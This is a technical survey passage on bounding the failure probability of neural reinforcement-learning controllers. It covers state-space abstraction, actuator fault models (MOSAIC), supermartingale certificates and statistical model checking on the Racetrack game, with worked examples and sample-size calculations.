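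An optional shortcut limits the number of regions. When a new region lies inside one the program has already visited, the program uses the old region instead. The bound remains valid because the old region covers everything in the new one. But the bound now includes the risks of the whole larger region, including parts the agent could not have reached.

### What the three tasks showed

In the bouncing-ball task, the agent can hit the ball with a paddle and fails if the ball stops bouncing. The ball starts at a height between 5 and 9, with a speed between −1 and 1, and the horizon is 20 steps. In the cruise-control task, a car with two actions follows another car for 7 steps and must not run into it. The pendulum agent can push left, push right or do nothing, and its horizon is 6 steps. Bacci and Parker trained all the agents with proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm used for the three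 small games. The table gives some of their results, from a four-core desktop computer.

| Task | Shape | φ | Reuses old regions | Regions | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Rectangle | 0.1 | yes | 1,727 | 0.63 | 30 |
| Ball | Octagon | 0.1 | yes | 2,489 | 0.0 | 33 |
| Ball | Rectangle | 0.1 | no | 18,890 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Ball | Octagon | 0.1 | no | 13,437 | 0.0 | 111 |
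| Car | Rectangle | 0.5 | yes | 593 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car | Octagon | 0.5 | yes | 801 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Car | Rectangle | 0.5 | no | 3,981 | 0.17 | 64 |
| Car | Octagon | 0.33 | yes | 1,415 | 0.078 | 60 |
| Car | Rectangle | 0.33 | no | 11,334 | 0.040 | 176 |
| Car | Octagon | 0.33 | no | 7,609 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | Rectangle | 0.5 | yes | 1,494 | 0.057 | 71 |
| Pendulum | Rectangle | 0.5 | no | 5,436 | 0.057 | 69 |

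For the same bouncing-ball policy, rectangles with reuse of old regions give an upper bound of 0.63, and octagons give 0.0. Both bound the same quantity, so the 0.63 comes almost entirely from the abstraction. An engineer who had tried only rectangles with reuse might have rejected a good controller. Keeping the rectangles but turning off reuse lowers the bound to 0.006.

Bacci explains that some rectangles grew so large that they contained most of the other states the agent visited. When one of them touched a failure state, the bound jumped. The refinement step left these rectangles whole because the policy behaved much the same throughout each one, and it did not account for differences in how dangerous the states were. Bacci suggests that a future version should also split regions whose upper and lower bounds on failure are far apart.

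For cruise control the bound falls by a factor of 20, from 0.62 to 0.031, and the calculation takes about five times as long. If p_safe were 0.05, the policy would pass only with φ = 0.33 and without reuse. Bacci also tried shapes with sides sloped to follow the boundary between the network's preferred actions. On one part of the state space this reduced the number of regions from 334 octagons to 25. But with φ = 0.33 and reuse, the bound was 0.47, worse than the 0.078 for ordinary octagons. Bacci again attributes this to large regions absorbing the smaller ones around them.

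The exact calculation for a single starting state could help show how much of the remaining 0.031 reflects a real chance of failure. A seven-step run involves at most 128 sequences of actions, so an analyst could repeat the calculation for thousands of starting states. The highest failure probability found this way is a lower bound on the worst case. A result of 0.03 would make further refinement pointless, but a result of 0 would leave the question open, because the dangerous starting states might lie between the ones tested.

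The pendulum was the hardest task, with three actions instead of two and strongly non-linear motion. With rectangles, a horizon of 7 steps exceeded the three-hour limit, and with octagons even 6 steps did. Six or seven steps cover only a short stretch of driving or balancing. Extending the bound to the next stretch would require a proof that the agent always ends one stretch inside the region where the next may begin.

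None of the three tasks has a deadline, so a car that dropped far behind the one in front would still satisfy the safety property. The same abstraction could give a lower bound on the probability of arriving on time if the analyst counted a region as the goal only when all of its states were goal states, and had the program take the smallest probability instead of the largest. Coarse regions would make this bound too low.

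### What full observation excludes

Bacci and Parker don't model partial observability, so the network's input is the true state. Their cruise-control result therefore doesn't cover a car whose radar misreads the gap, or one that must guess from past behaviour whether the driver ahead is about to brake. It also doesn't cover a network with memory.

Bounded sensor error would be fairly easy to add for a policy without memory. If a reading can be off by up to 2 metres, the analyst can widen each region by 2 metres on both sides when bounding the network's outputs, while leaving the physical region unchanged. The output ranges would widen, so the failure bound would rise. Hidden intentions are harder to add, because the state would have to include them and the model would have to describe how they change.

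The physics in the model is also deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. Modelling gusts of wind, or a lead car that brakes at random, would require adding probabilities or worst-case choices to the model.

### Training the agent on regions from the start

Much of the work above goes into finding out what a network does across a region. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid this by dividing the state space into cells before training. The network learns action probabilities for each cell and can't distinguish between states in the same cell. Zhang had proposed this idea, called abstract training, to make learned controllers easier to verify with existing model checkers.

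In the braking example, the probability could be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.88 within the region. With abstract training, the program evaluates the network once per cell, without integer programming, and gets one number that holds for the whole cell. The remaining uncertainty comes from the motion, because states that start in one cell can end up in several others and the model must allow for all of them.

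Yang and colleagues model the trained agent's behaviour as an MDP and compute two types of upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. They keep the MDP smaller by reusing abstract states based on the cells. They report tighter bounds over longer horizons, with less computation, than the best existing method.

Abstract training requires the agent to be built for verification, so unlike Bacci and Parker's method, it can't check an agent that has already been trained in the usual way. Large cells can also limit the agent's performance, because the car would have to respond in the same way to gaps that call for different responses. Small cells avoid this, but their number grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and four give 100 million.

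### When nobody has the equations of motion

All the calculations so far require a formula for the next state. Guo, Lee and colleagues point out in *RAVE* that earlier verification techniques assumed a known formula and a deterministic policy, but in real environments the formula may be unknown and the policy may be random. Bacci and Parker allowed random policies but still needed the formula. *RAVE* adds two approximation strategies to existing verification techniques so that they can work without either assumption. Guo and colleagues prove that the approach guarantees a policy's safety while the policy runs, and they report that agents kept their performance on the three tasks tested.

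This kind of guarantee requires an assumption about the states nobody has observed. Recorded motion shows where the car went from certain speeds and gaps, but not where it would go from the values in between. The analyst has to assume, for instance, that a small change in speed causes only a small change in the next position. If a patch of ice violates that assumption, the proof no longer applies to the car.

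### Certificates with no time limit

An analyst can sometimes prove that a deterministic policy is safe for all time by finding an invariant, a set of safe states that the agent never leaves. Bacci considers invariants highly unlikely for random policies, because every action has at least a small probability in every state, so the agent would have to stay inside the set under any sequence of actions. For these policies, an analyst can sometimes prove instead that the probability of ever failing is small.

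One way to do this is to find a function V that gives each state a number, as a rough measure of its danger. V must never be negative, and its average value after the next step must never be higher than its current value. The second condition makes V a supermartingale. If V starts at V₀, the probability that it reaches a higher level L is at most V₀/L, however long the run lasts.

Imagine a robot ten paces from a ledge. At each step it moves one pace away from the ledge with probability 2/3 and one pace towards it with probability 1/3. Let V = (1/2)ᵈ, where d is the distance in paces. The average value of V after one step is

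(2/3) · (1/2)ᵈ⁺¹ + (1/3) · (1/2)ᵈ⁻¹ = (1/2)ᵈ · (1/3 + 2/3) = (1/2)ᵈ,

so it doesn't rise. At the ledge V is 1, and at the start it is (1/2)¹⁰. The probability that the robot ever falls is therefore at most 1/1,024. There are infinitely many states and no time limit, but the proof looks only one step ahead.

The proof depends on the robot being able to wander arbitrarily far from the ledge. If a wall kept it within ten paces, it would eventually fall with probability 1, like the Crazy Climber player, so no function could prove a lower probability. Likewise, a certificate for a random driver may be useful only if the journey is finite.

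A reach-avoid supermartingale adds the destination. To show that the agent reaches its goal with probability at least p and meets no unsafe state on the way, V has to satisfy these conditions:

- V is never negative and is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- In every state outside the goal where V is below 1/(1 − p), the average value of V after the next step is lower by at least some fixed amount ε.

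The probability that V ever climbs from 1 to 1/(1 − p) is at most 1 − p. The steady decrease keeps the agent from wandering forever, since V can't fall below zero.

The decrease in V also gives a loose bound on how long the agent takes. The agent reaches the goal, or V reaches the danger level, within 1/ε steps on average, so the probability that neither has happened after n steps is at most 1/(εn). The agent therefore arrives safely within n steps with probability at least p − 1/(εn). For p = 0.95 and ε = 0.01, it arrives safely within 2,000 steps with probability at least 0.90.

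Researchers can rarely write V by hand for a neural policy, so they train a second network to serve as V. Training on samples doesn't prove that the conditions hold at every state, so a separate check is needed, typically one that tests a fine grid of points with enough margin to cover the gaps between them. This works only if V and the system's motion change at a limited rate from one state to the next. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) describes such certificates as a way to learn policies for systems with random disturbances that come from the surroundings, not the policy. The conditions on V would be the same for a random policy, since they concern only the average over what may happen next.

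Some researchers build certificates from sampled runs instead. Prashant and Easwaran, in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explain that such a certificate separates behaviour known to be safe from the unknown. Its bounds get worse when uncertain transitions or hostile disturbances push the agent into states it has rarely explored.

Vinzent and colleagues handle unlimited horizons differently. They assume that the neural policy is deterministic, the state variables are whole numbers, and the randomness comes from the environment. Their program groups states by which linear conditions they satisfy, such as x + y ≤ 1. When the resulting model shows too high a probability of failure, the program checks whether real runs of the agent could fail that often. If they could not, it adds conditions that separate the states it had wrongly grouped together.

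Because the program searches for real unsafe runs, it can produce lower bounds as well as upper ones. In a task of stacking four blocks, it showed that one policy's worst-case probability of ever failing is between 0.17 and 0.19. For several policies on larger versions, it found a probability of at least 0.95, which shows that those policies are unsafe. Bacci and Parker's figure of 0.63 could not show this for their policy. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Even so, the program completed its analysis on only 16 of 32 test cases within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, and for all four policies in a package-delivery task it could only bound the probability between 0.1 and 1.

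## Balancing a pole when the actuator repeats commands

Even if a deterministic policy always pushes a falling pole the right way, the pole may still fall because the motor sometimes carries out a push twice. Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents MOSAIC (MOdel SAfe Intelligent Control), an algorithm that bounds the probability that a neural controller fails within k steps when an actuator, such as a motor, loses or repeats commands.

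### The fault model

MOSAIC needs the policy π, a deterministic formula E(s, a) for the next state, and a fault model f. For each command, the fault model gives the probabilities of the command sequences that the actuator may execute in its place. The whole sequence takes place within one time step, and it may be empty. If E(s, w) is the state after sequence w, the agent moves from s to s′ with probability

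P(s, s′) = Σ f(π(s))(w),

where the sum runs over all sequences w with E(s, w) = s′. Bacci and Parker give two examples. In both, a is the command that the policy issues in state s, and p is the probability of a fault.

- If the actuator can lose a command, the state stays at s with probability p and becomes E(s, a) with probability 1 − p.
- If a command is "sticky", the actuator may execute it twice. The state becomes E(E(s, a), a) with probability p and E(s, a) with probability 1 − p.

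An analyst could use the same method to describe an actuator that confuses left and right, by giving the sequence "right" a positive probability when the command is "left".

In the lost-command example, the whole system holds still for a step when a command is lost. This suits a piece on a board better than a pole, which keeps falling when the motor misses a push. An analyst can fix the model by adding a "no push" command that the policy never issues and having the fault model execute it with probability p.

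Sticky commands also affect timing, because the second push takes as much physical time as the first but the model counts both as one step. Seven steps can therefore contain between 7 and 14 updates of the physics, or 8.4 on average if p = 0.2. This matters little for a bound on failure, but it would make checks of a deadline unreliable, because an agent whose commands kept repeating would seem to arrive early. The model also checks for failure only at the end of each step, so it does not count a failure if the pole passes the failure angle on the first push and comes back on the second.

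### A pole worked out by hand

In a simplified model, a pole's tilt x must stay between −1 and 1. In each step the tilt doubles, and a push then shifts it by 1. The policy pushes left if x is at least 0, which gives 2x − 1, and right otherwise, which gives 2x + 1. Without faults the pole never falls, because the new tilt stays between −1 and 1.

The motor now repeats each push with probability 0.2. From a tilt of 0.3, one push leads to −0.4 and a repeat leads to −1.8, so the pole falls. From 0.9, one push leads to 0.8 and a repeat leads to 0.6, so the pole stays up. A repeated push takes a tilt of x ≥ 0 to 4x − 3, which is below −1 whenever x is below 0.5. Applying the recursion for F(s, k) once more gives the probabilities for two steps. The results for tilts to the other side are symmetric.

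| Starting tilt | Falls within 1 step | Falls within 2 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 0.625 to 0.75 | 0 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2 |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| 0.875 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

An upright pole is in more danger than a tilted one here because two pushes overshoot so badly.

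An engineer can ask which starting states keep the failure probability below a threshold p_safe, or how high that probability is from the worst starting state. The first question is useful when the engineer can choose when to switch the controller on, and the second is needed when the engineer has no control over the start. With two steps and p_safe = 0.1, the safe starting states are the tilts of at least 0.75, and the worst starting states have a failure probability of 0.36. MOSAIC approximates both answers conservatively, so it may leave some safe states out of the safe set and may overstate the worst-case probability.

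### Finding regions with a single command

In the hand-worked example, a reader can see that the policy switches from one push to the other at x = 0. When the policy is a neural network, a program has to find such boundaries. Bacci and Parker trained their networks with deep Q-learning, in which the network estimates the future reward of each command and the agent issues the command with the highest estimate.

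To find the states where the network favours command a, MOSAIC adds a layer whose output is negative in exactly those states and positive elsewhere. With two commands, this output could be the other command's estimate minus the estimate for a. MOSAIC then uses branch and bound. It takes a box of states, which limits each variable to an interval, and computes lower and upper bounds on the added output.

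- If the upper bound is below 0, the agent issues a everywhere in the box, and the search there is over.
- If the lower bound is above 0, the agent issues a nowhere in the box, and again the search is over.
- Otherwise, the program cuts the box in half across its longest side and examines each half.

The added output for the simplified pole and the command "left" could be −x. It ranges from −0.8 to 0.4 on the box from −0.4 to 0.8, so the program cuts the box in half at 0.2. The agent always pushes left in the upper half, but the lower half is still undecided. The next cut, at −0.1, leaves only the box from −0.1 to 0.2 undecided, and every further cut halves the undecided part.

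With more than one variable, the boundary is usually a sloping line or a curve, which boxes can't follow exactly. The program needs many small boxes along it and stops at a chosen precision. For the guarantee to hold, the model must allow every command that is still possible in the leftover boxes.

The bounds on the output come from a simplified description of each ReLU neuron. If a neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the program requires only that its output y be at least 0, at least x and at most u(x − l)/(u − l). For inputs between −1 and 1, this allows an output of up to 0.5 at x = 0, where the true output is 0. The error shrinks as the boxes get smaller. Once a neuron's input has the same sign throughout a box, the program can describe the neuron exactly.

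### Faults as branches of the model

After this search, each piece of a region has one known command, and the fault model gives fixed probabilities. The abstraction is therefore an ordinary MDP, without the probability ranges that random policies require. PRISM solves it, again using the most dangerous position in each region, so the result is an upper bound on the true probability.

For a sticky command with p = 0.2, the program creates two branches from each piece. One has probability 0.8 and leads to a box that contains every result of executing the command once. The other has probability 0.2 and leads to a box that contains every result of executing it twice. The program then continues from each new box in the same way.

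In the simplified pole example, a single push from the box between 0.5 and 1 leads to the box from 0 to 1, and a repeated push leads to the box from −1 to 1. Both boxes contain tilts from which a repeated push at the next step would make the pole fall, so the two-step bound is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2. If p_safe is 0.1, this starting box fails the test.

MOSAIC then refines the abstraction by splitting the starting boxes that failed and rebuilding their branches. Suppose it splits this box at 0.75. From the upper half, a single push leads to tilts between 0.5 and 1, where repeating the push once cannot cause a failure. A failure now requires two repeats in a row, so the bound drops to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and the upper half passes. The lower half's bound stays at 0.2.

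If the program cut every region into three pieces, the number of branches would grow sixfold at each step, so one starting box would produce 6⁷, or about 280,000, branches after seven steps. MOSAIC stores the boxes in a spatial index, a structure also used for maps, to avoid analysing the network again for areas it has already covered. Repeated commands also make the boxes looser, because the program applies the equations of motion twice in one step and each application can add unreachable states.

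### Results for the pendulum and the cart-pole

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on two tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard training environments. In the pendulum task, the controller turns a pole left or right about a pivot at one end. It fails if the pole leans so far that the motor can no longer bring it back. The state is the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the cart-pole task, the pole stands on a cart that can move left or right within fixed bounds, and the state also includes the cart's position and speed, making four variables in total.

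Every command was sticky with probability 0.2. Bacci and Parker trained new controllers with this fault present so the controllers could learn to allow for it. Each controller was a network with three layers of 64 neurons, trained for 6,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Bacci and Parker then computed failure bounds over 7 steps on a four-core desktop computer.

| Task | Variables | Abstract states | Time |
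|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | about 160,000 at first, 225,000 after 50 refinement steps | about 50 minutes |
| Cart-pole | 4 | about 75,000 | about 30 minutes |

For the pendulum, Bacci and Parker mapped the upper bound for each range of starting angles and velocities without fixing a value of p_safe. The bound was 0 in part of the map. The 50 refinement steps lowered the bounds in many places and revealed more safe areas, but increased the number of abstract states by about 40 percent. For the cart-pole, the bound was close to 0 in large parts of the starting space.

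The task with more variables needed fewer states. The size of the model depends on the number of variables, but also on how often the controller's command changes within a region and how soon boxes touch a failure state. Results from these two tasks are therefore weak evidence of how the method would handle six or eight variables.

### What the bounds assume about faults

If the bound is 0, no pattern of repeated commands over the seven steps leads to failure. The abstraction includes every such pattern, even seven repeats in a row, which has a probability of only about 0.00001. The guarantee therefore holds for any fault rate and for faults that come in clusters. It also holds against an attacker who chooses which commands to repeat, provided that no command runs more than twice.

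Bounds above 0 depend on the fault rate and on the assumption that faults are independent. Suppose that a pole falls only if the first three commands all repeat. If faults are independent, the probability of three repeats is 0.2³ = 0.008. A worn motor might also repeat a fifth of its commands overall, but in bursts, with an 80 percent chance that each repeat is followed by another. The probability would then be 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128, or 16 times as high. MOSAIC's fault model can't represent this directly because it depends only on the current command. The analyst would have to record in the state whether the previous command repeated. Permanent faults, as in the later braking example, need a similar record.

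When the fault rate p is uncertain, assuming its highest plausible value can understate the risk of a fall. If the simplified pole starts at a tilt between 0.5 and 0.625, a repeated first push brings it to a safer position. Its probability of falling within two steps is (1 − p) · p, which is 0.16 for p = 0.2, 0.25 for p = 0.5 and only 0.09 for p = 0.9. An analyst who knows only a range for p should therefore check the whole range, for instance with an interval MDP.

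Seven steps are less than 1 percent of the longest training episode, so a controller that always failed on the eighth step could still get a bound of 0. MOSAIC bounds only failure, so a pendulum that stayed just short of the failure angle for all seven steps would count as safe, even though the controller's job is to bring it upright.

### Longer horizons since 2024

Later work has removed the seven-step limit for some kinds of randomness, but has made much less progress on the number of variables. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, mention a run time of up to 50 minutes for just seven steps as a drawback of building such models. They train a neural network to serve as a barrier certificate, a function B similar to V in the example of the robot near the ledge. In one version, B is never negative and is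 at least λ in every unsafe state, and its average value may rise by at most c in each step. The probability of staying safe for T steps from s₀ is then at least

1 − (B(s₀) + cT)/λ.

If B(s₀) = 0.01, c = 0.001 and λ = 1, the bound is 0.983 for 7 steps and 0.89 for 100, and it becomes useless at 990. A longer horizon weakens the bound but doesn't require a larger model. Zhi and colleagues tested their approach on a pendulum, a cart-pole and two other control tasks, with noise in the sensors but not the actuators. They assume the policy's commands change gradually with its input, so a small sensor error changes the command only a little. However, a repeated command can cause a large error in any state.

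The reach-avoid certificates described earlier also cover arrival at a goal. Proving a success probability of 0.999999 requires V to rise from at most 1 at the start to at least 1,000,000 in the unsafe states. Such a steep function requires an extremely fine grid of test points. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to represent the logarithm of V, which has to rise only from 0 to about 13.8. They also compute tighter limits on how steep the networks can be.

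For a pendulum, they proved a probability of 0.999999 in an average of 137 seconds. Their implementation of the older method took 721 seconds to prove 0.8 and could not reliably prove 0.9 within half an hour. With three variables, the new method reached 0.999999 on one task and 0.9999 on another, in less than 10 minutes on average. With four variables, it reached 0.9999 within 90 minutes in only 5 of 10 runs. The guarantee does not limit how long arrival takes. Training also adjusts the policy during the search for a certificate, whereas MOSAIC checks the controller without changing it.

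In principle, such a certificate could cover sticky commands. With a = π(s), the condition on the average value of V would become

(1 − p) · V(E(s, a)) + p · V(E(E(s, a), a)) ≤ V(s) − ε.

But the check between grid points again requires commands to change gradually with the state, so it cannot be used on a controller that switches abruptly between left and right. None of the questions in Badings, Koops and colleagues' evaluation concerns actuator faults.

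*Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) comes closer to what balancing requires because it gives a lower bound on the probability that a system avoids unsafe states, reaches a target region and stays there. One of its examples is an inverted pendulum with a neural controller. The randomness is a continual disturbance of the motion, unlike an occasional lost or repeated command.

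Other researchers have studied how much of a guarantee still holds when the system changes after verification, for example because a motor wears out. *VeRecycle* (2025) reclaims probabilistic guarantees after such a change, using an example that involves spilled water. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles new obstacles by repairing the certificate only near them. This was 17.3 times faster on average than retraining from scratch in the cases where retraining worked. The resulting guarantee covers all future time steps but requires deterministic motion, so it doesn't apply to random actuator faults.

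Research also covers actuator faults in larger systems, but with weaker guarantees. *Conformal Prediction of Motion Control Performance for an Automated Vehicle* (2024) studies a vehicle with degraded or failed actuators that can be described by a model with up to 10 state variables. A neural network predicts a range for how well the vehicle will follow its planned motion, and conformal prediction sets the width of that range from recorded errors. The range contains the true value with a chosen frequency if future drives resemble the recorded ones, but this doesn't bound the probability that a particular neural controller will crash.

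## Racetrack: estimating crashes and on-time arrivals by simulation

MOSAIC's model of the pendulum had about 160,000 abstract states for only seven steps. Statistical model checking needs no such model. It simulates the agent many times, counts how often the property holds and uses statistics to limit the error of the estimate. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to neural networks that choose the actions in an MDP, and tested it on Racetrack, a simple driving game.

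### A car on a slippery grid

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game. A car starts at rest on a track drawn on squared paper and has to cross the goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the driver changes the horizontal and vertical speeds by −1, 0 or 1 each, which gives nine actions, and the car moves by its new velocity. To imitate a slippery road, the simulation ignores the chosen change with a fixed probability, usually 20 percent. The car then keeps moving at its old velocity, whereas a lost command in Bacci and Parker's work freezes the system.

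Suppose the car approaches a wall at 3 cells per step, has five free cells ahead and brakes at every step. If every command works, it moves 2 cells, then 1, then stops. A failed command at speed 3 adds 3 cells to the stopping distance, one at speed 2 adds 2 and one at speed 1 adds 1. The car can afford two extra cells, so it stops in time if nothing fails, if one or two commands fail at speed 1, or if one fails at speed 2. The probability of this is

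0.8³ × (1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2) = 0.737,

and the car crashes with probability 0.263. A sixth free cell lowers the risk to 0.136. With five cells and a failure rate of 50 percent, it is 0.72.

### Sampling the chain

The networks in the Racetrack experiments receive 15 numbers, including the car's position, its velocity and the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions. They have two hidden layers of 64 neurons and one output per action. The researchers trained them with deep Q-learning, so the policy is deterministic and all the randomness comes from the noise.

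As in the three small games, fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Here, however, the program never lists the chain's states or solves equations for them. It draws runs from the chain one at a time:

1. Pass the current state to the network and read off its action.
2. Draw a random number to decide whether the action takes effect.
3. Move the car and check whether its path crossed a wall or the goal line.
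4. Repeat until the car crashes, reaches the goal or has made 10,000 steps.

If the network picks an action that the model doesn't allow, the run ends in a separate "stalled" state, so the mistake stays visible. In the language-model experiments, the parser could hide such a mistake by substituting a default action.

The program stores only the current state and the running totals, so its memory use doesn't grow with the size of the model. One call to the network took 1 to 4 milliseconds in these experiments. A larger network would make each call slower but wouldn't complicate the statistics.

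### How many runs are enough

Let q be the true probability of a crash and q̂ the share of n independent runs that end in one. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

P(|q̂ − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

The right-hand side is at most δ when n is at least ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). For an error of 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, this is 3.689/0.0002, so 18,445 runs suffice. The formula does not depend on the number of states or the length of a run. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs, but raising the confidence to 99.99 percent with ε still at 0.01 only increases it to 49,518.

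A different calculation applies when no run fails. If the true failure probability is p, all n runs succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. After n runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on p is therefore about 3/n.

| Claim at 95 percent confidence | Runs |
|---|---|
| Estimate is within 0.05 of the true probability | 738 |
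| Estimate is within 0.01 | 18,445 |
| Estimate is within 0.001 | 1,844,440 |
| Failure probability is at most 1 in 100, no failure seen | 299 |
| Failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000, no failure seen | 2,995 |
| Failure probability is at most 1 in a million, no failure seen | about 3 million |

The confidence level applies to each estimate separately. An analyst who tests 1,000 starting positions at 95 percent confidence must allow for about 50 estimates with larger errors than stated. To be 95 percent confident in all of them together, the analyst can divide δ by 1,000, which raises the requirement to 52,984 runs per position.

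Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs large enough for the worst case, a probability near one half. Methods that adapt to the observed results can stop much sooner when nearly every run ends the same way. In the Racetrack experiments, barely trained networks almost always crashed and well-trained ones almost always arrived, so both were quick to analyse. Networks with an intermediate amount of training took the most runs.

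The usual intervals based on the normal distribution are unreliable, though. Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues point out in *PyDSMC* that these intervals reach their stated confidence only on average over the possible true values. In the extreme case where 100 runs contain no crash, the sample has no spread, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 and seems to prove that the car never crashes. A car with a crash probability of 1 percent produces 100 clean runs 37 percent of the time, so a supposed 95 percent interval misses the true value at least that often.

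### What the maps showed

The researchers used three tracks, Barto-small, Barto-big and Ring. For each cell, they estimated the probability of a crash when the car started there at rest, and they coloured the map with the results. With 20 percent noise, the best network for Barto-small crashed with a probability below 0.1 from most cells. The best networks for Barto-big and Ring crashed more than half the time from significant parts of the track. Risk generally rose with distance from the goal, but Barto-small also had a dangerous left turn shortly before the finish.

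The researchers also estimated the probability of reaching the goal without a crash, because a car that never moves never crashes. On the Barto-big track, they raised the noise from 20 to 50 percent without retraining the network. They used an exact model checker to compute the highest probability any policy could achieve under the same conditions. Even the best policy couldn't always reach the goal, but the network matched it only near the finish line and did much worse elsewhere. Without the exact result, an engineer couldn't have told how much of the failure was due to the noise rather than the network.

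The networks' training rewards help explain such gaps. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, a crash lost between 20 and 50, and both were discounted by 1 percent per step. Suppose a fast route takes 15 steps but ends in a crash 10 percent of the time, while a slow one takes 40 steps and is safe. With a crash penalty of 50, the fast route is worth 0.99¹⁵ × (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50), or about 73 points, and the slow one is worth 0.99⁴⁰ × 100, or about 67. Training would favour the fast route even if the engineer cared only about arriving safely. Raising the penalty didn't easily fix this, because the networks then learned to stand still or drive in circles.

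Average reward can also hide a local failure. On Barto-big, training for 90,000 episodes instead of 70,000 increased the average reward slightly and the overall chance of reaching the goal. But in one area near the start of the track, that chance fell below 0.25. On Ring, a network that always trained from the starting line found the goal by the lower route first and never learned to drive on the upper part.

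*DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023) uses the estimates during training to correct such weaknesses. Training pauses at regular intervals while the program tests one representative state from each region. The program then starts more training runs in the weak regions or gives more weight to experience from those regions. This improved the reward across difficult maps and the probability of reaching the goal. The test is still a poor guide to a region whose representative is easier than its neighbours. On Racetrack the representative is a stationary car, so a car entering the same cell at high speed could be in far more danger.

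A mistake in a single state can also make a policy fail often. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) describes a Frozen Lake policy that agrees with an expert in every state but one, where it steps towards a hole. Its accuracy would be almost perfect, but it could still lose often if most runs passed through that state. Sampling whole runs accounts for this because it weights each state by how often the policy visits it.

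Training curves cannot replace these runs. Gros and colleagues compared the rewards recorded during training with separate test runs of the same agents, on Racetrack and other tasks. The training averages mostly lay outside the confidence intervals of the test results, and an agent saved at the peak of its training curve was substantially worse than the best version available during training. Training averages include the effects of exploratory moves and combine results from successive versions of the policy.

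### Larger tracks

To test how the method scales, the Racetrack researchers replaced each cell of Barto-big with a square of smaller cells. At the finest resolution the MDP had almost 150 million states, far more than the million-state grid on which Storm ran out of memory. The number of runs per starting cell barely increased, but the time per starting cell grew in proportion to map size, mostly because each run took longer.

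Testing every cell in the scaling study still took 158,377 hours of processing, or about 18 years on one machine. Because the runs are independent, the researchers could spread them over many processors, which is much harder with a calculation that has to keep the whole model in memory.

### Arrival times

The same runs also provide an estimate of the probability that a car arrives safely within k steps. The program records the step at which each car reaches the goal, counts a crashed car as never arriving, and computes the share of cars that have arrived by step k. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality shows that 18,445 runs are enough to estimate this probability within 0.01 for every k at once, with 95 percent confidence. An engineer can therefore look at the results before deciding which deadlines the car can meet, without any further correction.

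Estimates of average arrival time are harder to guarantee. If a run can last up to 10,000 steps, a few very long runs can shift the average a lot. Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 184 million runs to estimate the average run length to within one step. Fewer may be enough when long runs are rare, but proving that they're rare requires separate evidence.

*PyDSMC* has built-in properties for the number of steps until a run ends and the probability of reaching the goal. It works with any simulator that uses Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments, so users don't have to write out the MDP. It helps to read the two properties together, because a short run can mean either that the car reached the goal quickly or that it crashed early.

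### The slowest of 299 runs

An engineer may want a limit that holds for nearly all runs, rather than an estimate of a probability. If each run is scored, for example by its arrival time, the worst score among N sampled runs can serve as this limit. The probability that none of the N runs is among the worst share ε of all possible runs is (1 − ε)ᴺ. So with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, at most a share ε of all possible runs are worse than the worst one in the sample.

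With N = 299 and ε = 0.01, the confidence is just over 95 percent. If the slowest of 299 cars takes 40 steps, the engineer can say with that confidence that at most 1 percent of runs take longer than 40 steps or crash. This method needs far fewer than 18,445 runs, but the engineer can't choose the step limit beforehand, so the guarantee may be useless if the slowest car takes 400 steps.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (Krasowski, Akella and colleagues, 2022) applies the same calculation to a mobile robot. When a collision threatens, the robot must turn aside in a prescribed direction. The learned agent makes small changes to the commands of a hand-written safe controller. A run scores −1 if it breaks the rule, and otherwise scores higher the closer the robot gets to its goal and the sooner it finishes. The learned agent's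 worst score in 50 runs was 0.221, so with 92.3 percent confidence it obeys the rule in at least 95 percent of runs.

The 0.221 figure is much less informative about on-time arrival. According to Krasowski and colleagues, most low scores came from robots that evaded correctly but ran out of time before they could return to their path and reach the goal, so the guarantee includes robots that were safe but late.

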